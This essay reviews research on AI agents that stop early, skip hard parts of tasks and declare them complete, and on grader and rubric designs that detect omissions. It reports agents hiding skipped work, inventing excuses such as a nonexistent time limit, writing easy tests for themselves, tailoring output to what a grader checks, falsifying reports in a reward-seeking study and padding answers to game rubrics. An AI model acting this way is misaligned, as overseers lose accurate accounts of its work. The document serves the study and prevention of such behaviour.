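The most detailed account is Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay about working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left something undone and then reported that it had finished. For example, when Greenblatt told it to work autonomously and thoroughly on a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't say so in its report. The skipped parts were typically harder or more likely to go wrong, and difficult to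 check with a program.

Some details suggest that the agent may have known its work was unfinished. As in the asynchronous-code task, it usually admitted this as soon as Greenblatt asked. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the agent often made an excuse, such as a time limit that didn't exist. Greenblatt eventually set up a program that kept the agent running until it printed a sentence declaring the task thoroughly complete, but it sometimes printed the sentence with work still undone. Greenblatt is cautious about interpreting this because he can't tell whether the agent knew about the gap when it decided to stop.

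He didn't count how often agents skipped easy and hard parts, and he notes that his long, difficult, unsupervised tasks probably make the problem more common. His description also only partly fits the threshold formula. If a part is hard to check, the grader may miss a bad attempt as easily as an omission. The formula therefore predicts more bluffing than skipping on such parts, unless failed attempts tend to leave visible signs, such as error messages.

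Fu's coding agents wrote themselves easy tests and stopped when those passed, and he saw the same behavior in office work. The agent guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, delivered something that barely met that standard, though it could have done considerably better. Fu says the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable, which is the opposite of what one would expect if agents stopped only because they lacked ability. But he gives no rates and says the cause is still unclear.

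In BABA-Bench, the simulated patient-care benchmark, the 14 models failed to reach all the required outcomes in 1,053 of 1,974 runs. In 744 of those failures, the agent called the "finish" tool with required work still open, and in 219 it reached the limit of 150 actions. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had taken at least one action that could have changed the case, so agents usually did part of the work and then stopped.

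Vasudevan and colleagues think agents fail mainly because they don't find a way to reach the required outcomes. They gave two models a verified sequence of steps that reaches every outcome without breaking a rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash then passed 91.5% of its runs, up from 29.8%, and Muse Spark 1.2 passed 97.2%, up from 44.0%. A general tendency to stop early can't explain most of these two models' failures, since both usually finished the task when they were given the steps.

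The result is still compatible with a learned habit of skipping risky work. The route listed the steps the case required, but it also made each step more likely to succeed, so an agent that skips whatever it expects to fail would skip less once it had the route. A test could separate these effects by giving the agent a list of the required outcomes, which it doesn't normally see, without explaining how to reach them. If the agent still finished with items undone, the reason couldn't be that it didn't know what the case required.

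Many agents may also have believed they were done. Agents clearly claimed the case was complete in 717 closing summaries, but 233 of those came from runs that hadn't reached every outcome. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* similarly attributes many voluntary early exits to agents checking their own work poorly.

### A controlled case from factual writing

The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments that train models to write accurate answers, vary the reward, and measure what the models then write. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer open questions such as requests for a biography. The model had no tools, so it wasn't an agent, but it did have to choose which facts to include or leave out.

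An automatic checker called VeriScore splits each answer into separate claims and searches the web for evidence on each one. If T is the total number of claims and F is the number with support, the reward for a properly formatted answer is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are true. The second rewards detail, with each extra fact adding less than the one before. In the third, W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

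On its own, the first term penalizes false claims but not missing ones, because the checker has no list of facts that the answer should contain. Compare a short answer with a much fuller one that has a few mistakes, leaving the judge's term aside and using natural logarithms:

| Answer | First term only | With λ = 0.01 | With λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, all true | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
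| Fifty claims, five of them false | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.27 |

The second answer has 45 true facts instead of ten, but it scores lower on the first term. The detail term puts the second answer ahead only if λ is above about 0.019.

Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that a model trained only for factuality learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. Their comparison of rewards doesn't quite show this. The win rate in the table is how often a separate model judge preferred the trained model's answer over the original model's.

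| Reward used in training | Precision | True claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

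With the precision-only reward, the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, but the number of true claims rose. The judge rated the answers lower even though they had become more detailed by the paper's measure.

The +1 in the denominator probably doesn't explain the extra detail. It discourages one-line answers, since a single true claim scores only 0.5 while ten score 0.91, but it has little effect on answers as long as these. Adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term if the claim's chance of being true is above F/(T+1). Without the +1, the threshold would be F/T. When reinforcement learning began, after a preliminary round of training, the model was averaging 17.5 true claims at 55.9% precision, or roughly 31 claims in all. The threshold was therefore about 54% with the +1 and 56% without it. Such a small difference is unlikely to have raised the number of true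 claims from 17.5 to 30, although the paper has no run without the +1 to confirm this.

A simpler explanation is that a model whose claims are right 55% of the time can raise its precision in two ways: it can drop the claims it is unsure of, or it can add claims that are almost certainly true. Chen and colleagues found that some of the facts in these answers were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

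That answer replaces the hard part with easy material. An agent could do the same by skipping module nine and writing extra documentation for the other modules. Counting true statements wouldn't reveal the omission, which may be why adding the detail term at λ = 0.01 lowered the win rate further. The judge's term worked better, and the paper's main model uses it without any reward for detail.

The paper gives some evidence that selecting for precision can also cut detail. In the preliminary round, the researchers generated ten answers to each question and trained the model on the most precise one. The number of true claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 as precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%. The same round also taught the model to reason at length before answering, so selecting the most precise answers may not be the only cause.

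These experiments show that a reward with no penalty for missing facts can move a model towards content that is unlikely to be marked wrong. They don't measure omissions directly, because nobody listed what each answer should include. A lower win rate could mean that answers left out relevant facts, included irrelevant ones, or both.

### What a model expects graders to reward

Training can build a habit of skipping work without the model learning anything about graders. But a model that has learned to predict what graders reward might also skip work on an unfamiliar task if it predicts that nobody will check for gaps.

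Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's behavior depends on such expectations. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages (checkpoints) of a run that trained it for capability, without safety training. They then trained two versions of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

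Each version then attempted a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. Breaking the promise let it complete the task. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator. Højmark and colleagues also studied harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 evaluations. On average, the grader's supposed preferences influenced later checkpoints more, while the model's choices when other authorities conflicted changed comparatively little. The trend was weaker and less consistent on ordinary programming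 exercises, which are closer to the library migration.

None of these tests measured omissions. If anything, the late checkpoint had the opposite fault, because it broke a promise to finish the task. The study does provide evidence that reinforcement learning can make behavior depend more on what the model thinks the grader wants. A similar experiment could compare a model that believes graders notice only errors with one that believes they check every part. If the first model left more hard parts undone, its beliefs about grading would be at least one cause.

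Some evidence suggests that models reason about this even without such documents. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check, then tailored their output to it. This closely resembles what Fu describes.

### Length penalties and context limits

Greenblatt himself suggests that agents may stop early because training rewarded them for being brief. Penalties for long outputs are common, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes several. One method states a target length in the prompt and penalizes the model for missing it. Another makes the penalty stronger when outputs run over the target and weaker when they are short.

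Such a penalty can teach a model to stop regardless of how good its work is. In one experiment, *StartLux-Decision* (2026) replaced the main reward with random noise but kept the length penalty, and nearly all the model's outputs still ended before the limit. With the main reward but no penalty, outputs were longer and more of them failed to end. The experiment doesn't show that length penalties make agents drop required work. The model makes predictions and doesn't carry out tasks with tools, and learning to stop was an improvement because many of the outputs that had failed to end were stuck in repetitive loops.

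A designer can try to avoid that problem by penalizing length only when the agent succeeds. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, does this. A successful attempt that uses n tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes) earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le N \\ 1-\alpha\ln(n/N) & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

where N is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. A failed attempt gains nothing by being short.

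However, this works only if the tests correctly detect whether the agent succeeded. Suppose they still pass when module nine uses the old library. If α is 0.1, converting all ten modules takes twice the free allowance, and converting the other nine fits within it, then the complete attempt earns 0.93 and the incomplete one earns 1. The length penalty acts like the effort cost c in the threshold formula, and it favors skipping module nine because the tests don't detect the omission.

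Limits on time or context can have the same effect. *FrogNano* gives a reward of 0.5 to an attempt that solves the task but reaches a limit on time, turns or text. If the tests missed the gap, an agent that skipped module nine and stopped within the limits would earn up to 1, while an agent that converted everything but hit a limit would earn 0.5.

Greenblatt found some evidence that agents stop early because they are running out of context. Opus 4.5, which had a 200,000-token context window, often declared itself finished just before reaching the limit. Opus 4.6 has a million-token window and left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which he attributes mostly to the larger window. But it still tended to stop early, at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. And in the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, agents left most reviews incomplete even though the files fit within every model's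 context window. Limited context therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a model might still carry over a habit of stopping early that it learned under tighter limits.

It is hard to tell from watching agents work whether they skip a part because it is long or because it is difficult, since hard parts usually take longer. If length is the cause, an agent should skip a long, routine part before a short, risky one, but if it skips parts to avoid a visible failure, it should skip the risky one first.

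### Short training episodes

An agent can also learn to stop early from examples in which every task was complete. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (*Back to Basics*, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use websites. Most of the roughly 3,100 basic training examples showed a single skill, such as setting a price filter with a slider. They kept an example only if a check failed before the agent acted and passed afterwards. The model learned by imitating these examples. It received no reward for its own attempts, and there was no grader that could pass unfinished work.

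Its success on new single-skill tasks rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. On longer tasks it began to stop early:

| Test | Median steps, before → after training | Success, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks on new practice websites | 18 → 9 | 38.7% → 39.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | 40 → 8 | 27.1% → 20.3% |
| WebVoyager | 80 → 9 | 45.5% → 32.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 → 14 | 17.9% → 8.6% |

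The fall in steps overstates how much useful work the agent dropped. On WebArena-Lite, the untrained model reached the 40-step limit in 56% of its runs, so it often used up its steps without succeeding. Even so, the trained model had learned from short tasks to stop after a few steps, and it did the same on tasks that needed more.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues then removed the final "done" step from every training example and trained the model again. The retrained model rarely stopped early, using all 40 steps in 96% of its WebArena-Lite runs. Its success rate was 22.5%, compared with 20.3% for the version that stopped early, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding a separate planner that broke each task into single-skill instructions helped much more, raising success to 36.4%. So the model had stopped too soon, but it also couldn't link its skills together, and giving it more steps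 didn't fix that.

Agents trained on longer episodes can have the opposite problem. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained with different limits on episode length. Agents with the shortest limit, labeled 4K, gave up too easily. Agents with the longest, 16K, recovered better on tasks that needed persistence, but they sometimes kept working on a script that was already correct and broke it. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the 16K agent succeeded in three and took nearly twice as many steps.

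These results are a strong reason not to infer a flaw in the grader from early stopping alone, because the length of past episodes can affect when an agent stops even if every training example is complete. But episode length doesn't by itself explain why an agent would skip a hard part in the middle of a task and go on to the easier parts. That pattern would point more clearly to difficulty as the cause.

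### Lack of skill

Some agents leave work undone because they can't do it or don't realize it is necessary. The verified routes in BABA-Bench are good evidence of this, and so is the effect of reasoning. When Vasudevan and colleagues lowered the reasoning setting, without giving the models any new incentive to do worse, the pass rate fell from 29.8% to 10.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 17.0% for Muse Spark 1.2.

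Making an agent continue is a useful test of whether it could have done more. Continuing didn't help the web agent, which suggests that stopping early wasn't its main problem. Fu, by contrast, says a crude loop that forced his agents to continue improved their work a lot. Greenblatt also got much more finished work by splitting tasks into smaller ones, having another agent review the result, and adding a new task for anything missing. Fu's and Greenblatt's agents seem to have been able to do at least some of what they left out.

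Smaller tasks and a reviewer could help agents even if training never rewarded them for leaving work out. Smaller tasks are easier to keep track of, and a reviewer would help an agent that never learned to check its work against the request. Several causes probably operate together. A model with weak planning may stop early because it has no next step planned, and if the grader overlooks the missing work, training may then reinforce stopping.

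### An experiment that could decide

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the claim, though a company could have run one privately. The test would train copies of one model with graders that differ only in how often they detect omissions.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to answering this question. The researchers trained models on puzzles in which they must gather evidence before answering. In one puzzle, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups one at a time. After it has ruled out two cups, it can guess between the other two or lift another. An ordinary outcome reward gives credit for a correct final answer even if it was a lucky guess. The paper's alternative calculates which answers the evidence still allows, then rewards the agent for continuing while more than one is possible and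 for answering once only one remains.

On three sets of puzzles, training with the alternative reward increased the share of runs in which models had enough evidence when they answered, from 8% to 51% on the first set, 0.4% to 12% on the second and 36% to 74% on the third. Training with the outcome reward instead made the models less accurate, on average, than the original models.

This shows that changing the reward can make agents stop early much less often. It doesn't test omission detection, because Sin and colleagues rewarded individual steps and their agents were guessing, not leaving out part of a deliverable. It also suggests that incentives alone are not a reliable way to predict behavior. With two cups left, a guess is right half the time, while lifting one more cup reveals the answer. The outcome reward shrinks over time, but unless one extra step reduces it by about half, an agent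 would get a higher average reward by lifting another cup. Yet training on that reward did not make the models more accurate.

For the library migration, the experiment could use many programs with ten modules each. The designer would first estimate p for every module by giving it to the untrained model as a separate task, perhaps 20 times. That way, a module isn't counted as hard just because the agent skipped it. The set should include short, hard modules and long, easy ones, so that difficulty and length don't always go together.

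During training, a complete set of hidden tests would determine whether each module was correct, broken or unconverted. The grader would then deliberately overlook some of the defects at random. It would deduct one point for each defect it reported, and every version would report 90% of the broken modules. The versions would differ only in how many unconverted modules they reported:

| Omissions the grader reports | Trying scores higher if p is above |
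|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.67 |

If the claim is right, the third version should learn to skip modules with a 50% chance of success, while the first two should learn to try them. All three should attempt modules with a 90% chance. The change may not be sharp, because an agent can't estimate its chances exactly and training changes its behavior gradually. But skipping should become more common as omissions are detected less often, especially for difficult modules.

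The other explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of lower omission detection | Modules most likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards undetected gaps | More skipping | Those the agent would probably get wrong |
| Length penalty or context limit | More skipping if leaving work out saves length | Long modules, or those near the end |
| Short training episodes | Little or none | Those that come after the agent's usual stopping point |
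| Lack of skill | Little or none | Those the agent can't convert or doesn't know about |

The main comparison should have no length penalty and enough room for every agent to finish. A second comparison could add a length penalty at each rate of detecting omissions. If the penalty causes skipping only when the grader misses omissions, neither the penalty nor poor detection explains the skipping on its own.

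*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes coding tasks that could be adapted for this experiment. Every stated requirement has one or more hidden checks, and the agent earns partial credit for the checks it passes, so a researcher could alter the result of one check without changing the task. But breaking any protected behavior reduces the whole reward to zero. That rule would have to change, because it can make stopping early the better choice even when the grader detects every omission. Suppose an agent has earned 0.8 points and has a 50% chance of gaining another 0.1 by attempting one more part. If the attempt also carries more than about a 6% chance of breaking a protected behavior, the agent's expected reward is higher if it stops.

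After training, the researchers should test all the agents on new programs, using complete tests that miss no defects. They should also give each agent the modules it skipped as separate tasks. An agent that still converts them at its original success rate left out work it could have attempted. If that rate has fallen, the agent may have lost the skill, or failed to develop it, through lack of practice. Each version would need several training runs, because two runs with identical settings can produce different habits by chance.

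The researchers could also test whether each agent skips fewer modules when told that someone will check every one. If it does, its behavior depends at least partly on what it expects the grader to notice. If it still skips the hard modules, better grading when the agent is in use may not be enough, and the developers would have to train it to stop.

If all the versions skipped parts equally often, that would be evidence against the claim, at least for that model and kind of task. Graders that miss omissions would still score incomplete work too highly, but Greenblatt's unfinished projects would more likely be due to context limits, short training tasks or poor planning.

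## Graders that list the required parts and check each one

A grader is less likely to overlook module nine if "module nine uses the new library" is already on a list and the grader has to answer yes or no. Checking listed facts one at a time helped model judges find omissions in clinical notes. A grader of agents' work can do the same in six steps:

1. Before looking at any attempt, read the instruction and the starting files, and write down every part that the finished work must contain.
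2. Mark each part as essential or supporting.
3. For each part, name the evidence that would show it is done, and where that evidence should be.
4. When an attempt comes in, check whether each part is present.
5. If a part is present, check whether it is correct.
6. Record each part as correct, wrong or absent.

The list has to be written before reading the agent's report, because someone who has just read a report on eight modules may list only eight. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write criteria from the instruction alone to avoid this kind of bias.

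For the library migration, the list might look like this:

| Part | Importance | Presence check | Correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules one to ten, each listed separately | Essential | The module calls the new library and no longer loads the old one | The module's tests give the same results as before |
| The file of packages the program installs | Essential | It names the new library and not the old one | The program installs and starts on a clean machine |
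| An entry in the change log, which the project's guide for contributors requires | Supporting | The log has a new entry | The entry names only modules that now use the new library |

The request mentions only the modules, and the other two parts come from the starting files. The module check looks for calls to the new library because an agent could otherwise pass by deleting code.

Suppose two agents each convert the first eight of ten modules. One leaves the last two alone, while the other breaks module nine and leaves module ten alone. A plain count gives both agents eight out of ten for the modules. The separate record lists two absent parts for the first agent, and one wrong part and one absent part for the second, so the designer can choose a deduction for each kind of defect and measure how often the grader catches it. Many graders don't keep this record. Under a prompt in *Rubric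 Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, the judge answers PRESENT if a response either makes a certain mistake or leaves out something it needed, so the answer doesn't show which of the two happened.

Marking parts as essential or supporting is useful partly because judges agree less often on the supporting ones. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model judges grading research reports gave the same verdict on 74% of the nice-to-have criteria and about 81% of the more important ones.

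Like a test suite, a list helps only with the parts it covers. If the list leaves out the package file but the grader looks for errors anywhere in the work, the agent still has an incentive to skip that file.

### Where the list comes from

| Source | Main advantage | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The task's author | Knows what the work is for | Needs that seem too obvious to write down |
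| A model | Can write thousands of lists cheaply | Unstated needs and fine detail |
| A reference solution | Shows that the requirements are achievable | Anything the reference itself left out |
| Many attempts | Reveals parts and failures nobody foresaw | Parts that every attempt skips |

Several people writing a list together can partly make up for each other's blind spots. For *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), at least three people agreed on the criteria for each of 77 everyday tasks, such as shopping and planning trips. The criteria included needs that a user would reasonably expect an agent to meet without being told, such as advice about cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. The curators then revised the criteria after trying them on pilot results. When a model judge and two people scored 72 parts of agents' work with these rubrics, the judge agreed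 with the people about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). That is good evidence that a model can apply such a list, but not that the list is complete. And three people per task is expensive if an agent trains on thousands of tasks.

Models are cheaper than people but write worse lists. In RubricBench, a judge picks the better of two responses. Judges that wrote their own criteria were right about 58% of the time at best, and human-written criteria raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work. They found that models check explicit instructions well but struggle to work out implicit ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar weakness in medicine, where generated rubrics captured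 some of the general intent but not the detailed clinical criteria. A model should therefore be able to list ten named modules easily, but it could easily miss the package file.

Asking several models to list the required parts can help, depending on how the designer merges the lists. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps only the items that a majority of models agree should be checked. This removes invented requirements, but it also removes real ones that few models list. Suppose each of five models independently has a 30% chance of listing the package file. A majority rule would keep it 16% of the time, while combining all the lists would keep it 83% of the time. To catch omissions, it seems better to start with every suggested item and then remove those that the task doesn't support.

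The same paper tests the list against a reference answer and treats any essential item that the reference fails as wrong or unnecessary. This is a sensible check on strictness, but it assumes that the reference is complete. Other designers write the list from a finished attempt. *CM2* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, turns recorded attempts into yes-or-no questions for about $0.10 each. If the recorded agent never updated the change log, the list will probably omit that step too. The list may also require incidental choices, such as the name of a helper function.

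Looking at many attempts can reveal problems that the instruction doesn't suggest, but it is unclear whether this makes a checklist more complete. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists written directly from an instruction with checklists written after a model had seen responses of varying quality and considered how they could fail. In a human evaluation on 50 instructions, the checklists based on responses scored higher for comprehensiveness (82 against 74). When GPT-4o evaluated the checklists for all 500 instructions, those based on responses scored slightly lower (65 against 69).

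This method, like having raters compare two attempts, helps less once agents have learned to skip the same part. The designer can reduce the problem by collecting attempts from different models or from early in training.

### Requirements the agent could not have known

If the list requires module nine to use a helper function that appears in the reference solution but not in the request or the starting files, a correct conversion could fail. OpenAI found this fault in some SWE-Bench Pro tests. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden tests from hidden requirements. If a specification asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, a grader can fairly test it on an unseen JSON file but can't fairly require YAML support. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) treats a test that demands unspecified internal details as a fault in the task, even when the agent's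 work also has faults.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says that a checker should test exactly what the task states, "no less or more". Taken literally, that would rule out checking the package file, which the request doesn't mention. *TestJack* (2026) offers a more practical definition for coding tasks, in which requirements include whatever follows from the prompt together with the documented behavior of the existing software. A similar rule for the migration would let the grader check any requirement the agent could have worked out from the request and the files. That would include the package file and the change log, but not the name of the helper function.

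Unfair requirements can also distort training. If no attempt meets one, it lowers every score in the group equally, so their ranking doesn't change. But if the list includes a hidden requirement for a long migration guide and a few agents happen to write one, training will reinforce writing guides that nobody asked for.

### Tracing each requirement to the files

In *INTERLOCK*, Hao, He and colleagues (2026) designed a system that creates practice tasks for agents and tracks where each requirement came from. Interlock starts with a map of a complete result, which links evidence to the decisions it should support, decisions to each other where they must agree, and each decision to all the records it affects. For example, an agent that books the right flight may also need to update a schedule and a budget, so stopping after the booking would leave work out.

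Each required result has four fields. For the library migration, they could be:

- **Evidence:** the request to replace the old library, and the files that show where the program uses it.
- **Scope:** all ten modules.
- **Condition:** the requirement applies to any module that loads the old library.
- **Outcome:** the module uses the new library and behaves as before.

The scope is especially important for omissions because it makes the judge consider all ten modules, including any that the agent never mentioned.

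Specialized agents use this map to write the starting files, the request and the rubric, and then Interlock runs two reviews. The coverage review traces each requirement from the map into the files, request and rubric, so it can detect requirements missing from both the request and the rubric, which would leave the rubric's list too short. The public-input review uses only the rubric and the material the graded agent will see. It checks that every criterion has a basis in that material, so that the rubric doesn't make unfair demands.

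The resulting tasks have a median of 17 starting files and 30 criteria. When Interlock calculates partial progress, it excludes any requested change that was already in place at the start, so an idle agent gets no credit for it. Interlock still checks that the agent preserved what it was supposed to leave alone.

In one task, Qwen3.6-27B had to schedule staff training and left out two of the six employees who were due for it. Its schedule and its publication records matched each other, so a judge looking only for inconsistencies could easily have missed the omission. But even a judge with a long list of criteria can miss errors. In a payroll task, the judge passed an attempt on all 29 criteria, although a separate audit by the researchers found that the agent had used a tax rate of 19.5% instead of 22%.

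Hao and colleagues also tested whether the judge's access to evidence mattered. They took one pool of attempts by Qwen3.6-27B and had two judges with the same rubrics choose the successful ones. One judge read a text description of the files before and after the work. The other could open the files and run its own checks. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each judge's selection:

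| Training examples chosen by | AutomationBench | JobBench Main | JobBench Easy | Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.3 | 14.1 | 54.5 | 74.0 |
| Judge that reads text | 13.2 | 15.1 | 56.5 | 75.3 |
| Judge that opens files and runs checks | 18.3 | 18.5 | 61.1 | 77.9 |

The scores are out of 100 on outside tests of business, professional and legal work. The judge that ran checks wrote only about 11% more text, so the comparison is strong evidence for letting judges inspect the work. But both judges had a list, so it can't show how much the list contributed. The coverage review would also be hard to apply to an ordinary user's request, which doesn't come with a map of everything it requires. A designer could still use the public-input review.

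### Accepting half of a requirement

Even with a good list, a judge may apply it badly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using a model judge and a rubric for each question. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and gₖ is 1 when the judge thinks the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is

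$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Rubric items have positive weights for things the answer should contain or do and negative weights for things it should avoid. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points if module nine uses the new library, 5 if its tests pass, and −2 if the agent changes unrelated code, and that avoiding the penalty counts as earning 2 points. A correct conversion that leaves unrelated code alone scores 12/12, or 1. If the conversion uses the library but fails the tests, it scores 7/12, or 0.58. An agent that does nothing still scores 2/12, or 0.17, because it has avoided the penalty. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used had only positive weights, with prohibitions worded as items such as "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

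They compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models then checked the results. Early in training, all three panel models rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The policy trained with the weak judge therefore increasingly earned points for things it hadn't done.

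Across both subjects and both judges, the researchers classified 53,447 of these mistaken credits. The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was to accept half of a two-part criterion, even though the judges had been instructed to pass a criterion only if every part was met. In another 17.9% of cases, the judge credited a claim that the answer never made, because the claim could be inferred from the context. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but in similar proportions.

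The natural remedy is to split compound criteria. "Module nine uses the new library and behaves as before" becomes a presence check and a correctness check, so a judge that finds the new library's name can credit only the first. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) gives a good test for when to stop splitting: each criterion should contain exactly one requirement that can fail on its own. Naming the required evidence in each criterion should also help with inferred claims, because the judge then has to find a particular line or test result.

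Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test splitting, and other work gives reasons for caution. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) points out that splitting an "A and B" criterion should raise scores, because an answer that meets only A now earns partial credit. Splitting an "A or B" criterion should lower them, because meeting only A used to earn full marks. The designer therefore has to decide whether a half-finished part deserves any points. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), splitting rubrics into single requirements and clarifying some of the wording increased agreement among model judges, but not between the judges and people.

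### When a completeness grader rewards padding

Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem that a better judge did not solve. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions as presence-based, which reward an answer for containing something, or absence-based, which reward it for avoiding errors or other faults. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the total weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%.

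| Type of criterion | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence-based | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer.

On the medical questions, with the stronger training judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

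The judges without a rubric were told to consider conciseness as one of five qualities and to mark down a long list with several errors. A reader who wanted a thorough answer might have been more forgiving of padding. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence-based criteria and worse answers as correlational, and they trained each version only once.

Later work suggests that the problem depends on the kind of writing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two model judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. Both judges almost always preferred the trained model for creative and other writing tasks, but they disagreed completely on science.

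A completeness grader can reverse the original asymmetry. If it detects missing parts more often than wrong ones and deducts the same for each, the agent scores higher by submitting a broken module nine than by skipping it, as with the fact-checking pipeline for clinical notes. If the grader doesn't penalize extras, the agent also gains by adding anything that might match a criterion. In the library migration, the agent might submit a broken module nine, unnecessary wrapper code and a long guide to both.

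### Checking that the content is correct and necessary

An obvious reply is to require every part of an answer to be factually correct and necessary. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reward called FORK, which divides an answer into units of about one sentence and checks each one for both. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among the sentences that address it, so five sentences repeating the same advice would get 0.2 each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit from all the criteria reaches a threshold set by the judge.

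Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. Recall, C, is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer satisfies. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$R = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

An answer that satisfies 80% of the criteria scores 0.85 if 90% of its sentences are useful, but only 0.44 if 30% are. The model can't make up for padding by covering a few more criteria.

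Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, also on medical questions, and compared several remedies. GPT-5.4 evaluated the results:

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | n/a | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
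| Rubric plus general criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Criteria added throughout training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK lowered recall by about three points and more than doubled precision. Checking each sentence for correctness and necessity worked far better than adding two general criteria to a long list, where a model can fail both and still score well. A version of FORK that only asked the judge whether each sentence was necessary reached 44.0%, so much of the benefit came from sentence-level checking and some from the method of sharing credit. The difference was smaller on science questions. The judge preferred the standard model's answers 38.6% of the time and, 61.5% of the time, those from a FORK version that gives recall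 slightly more weight.

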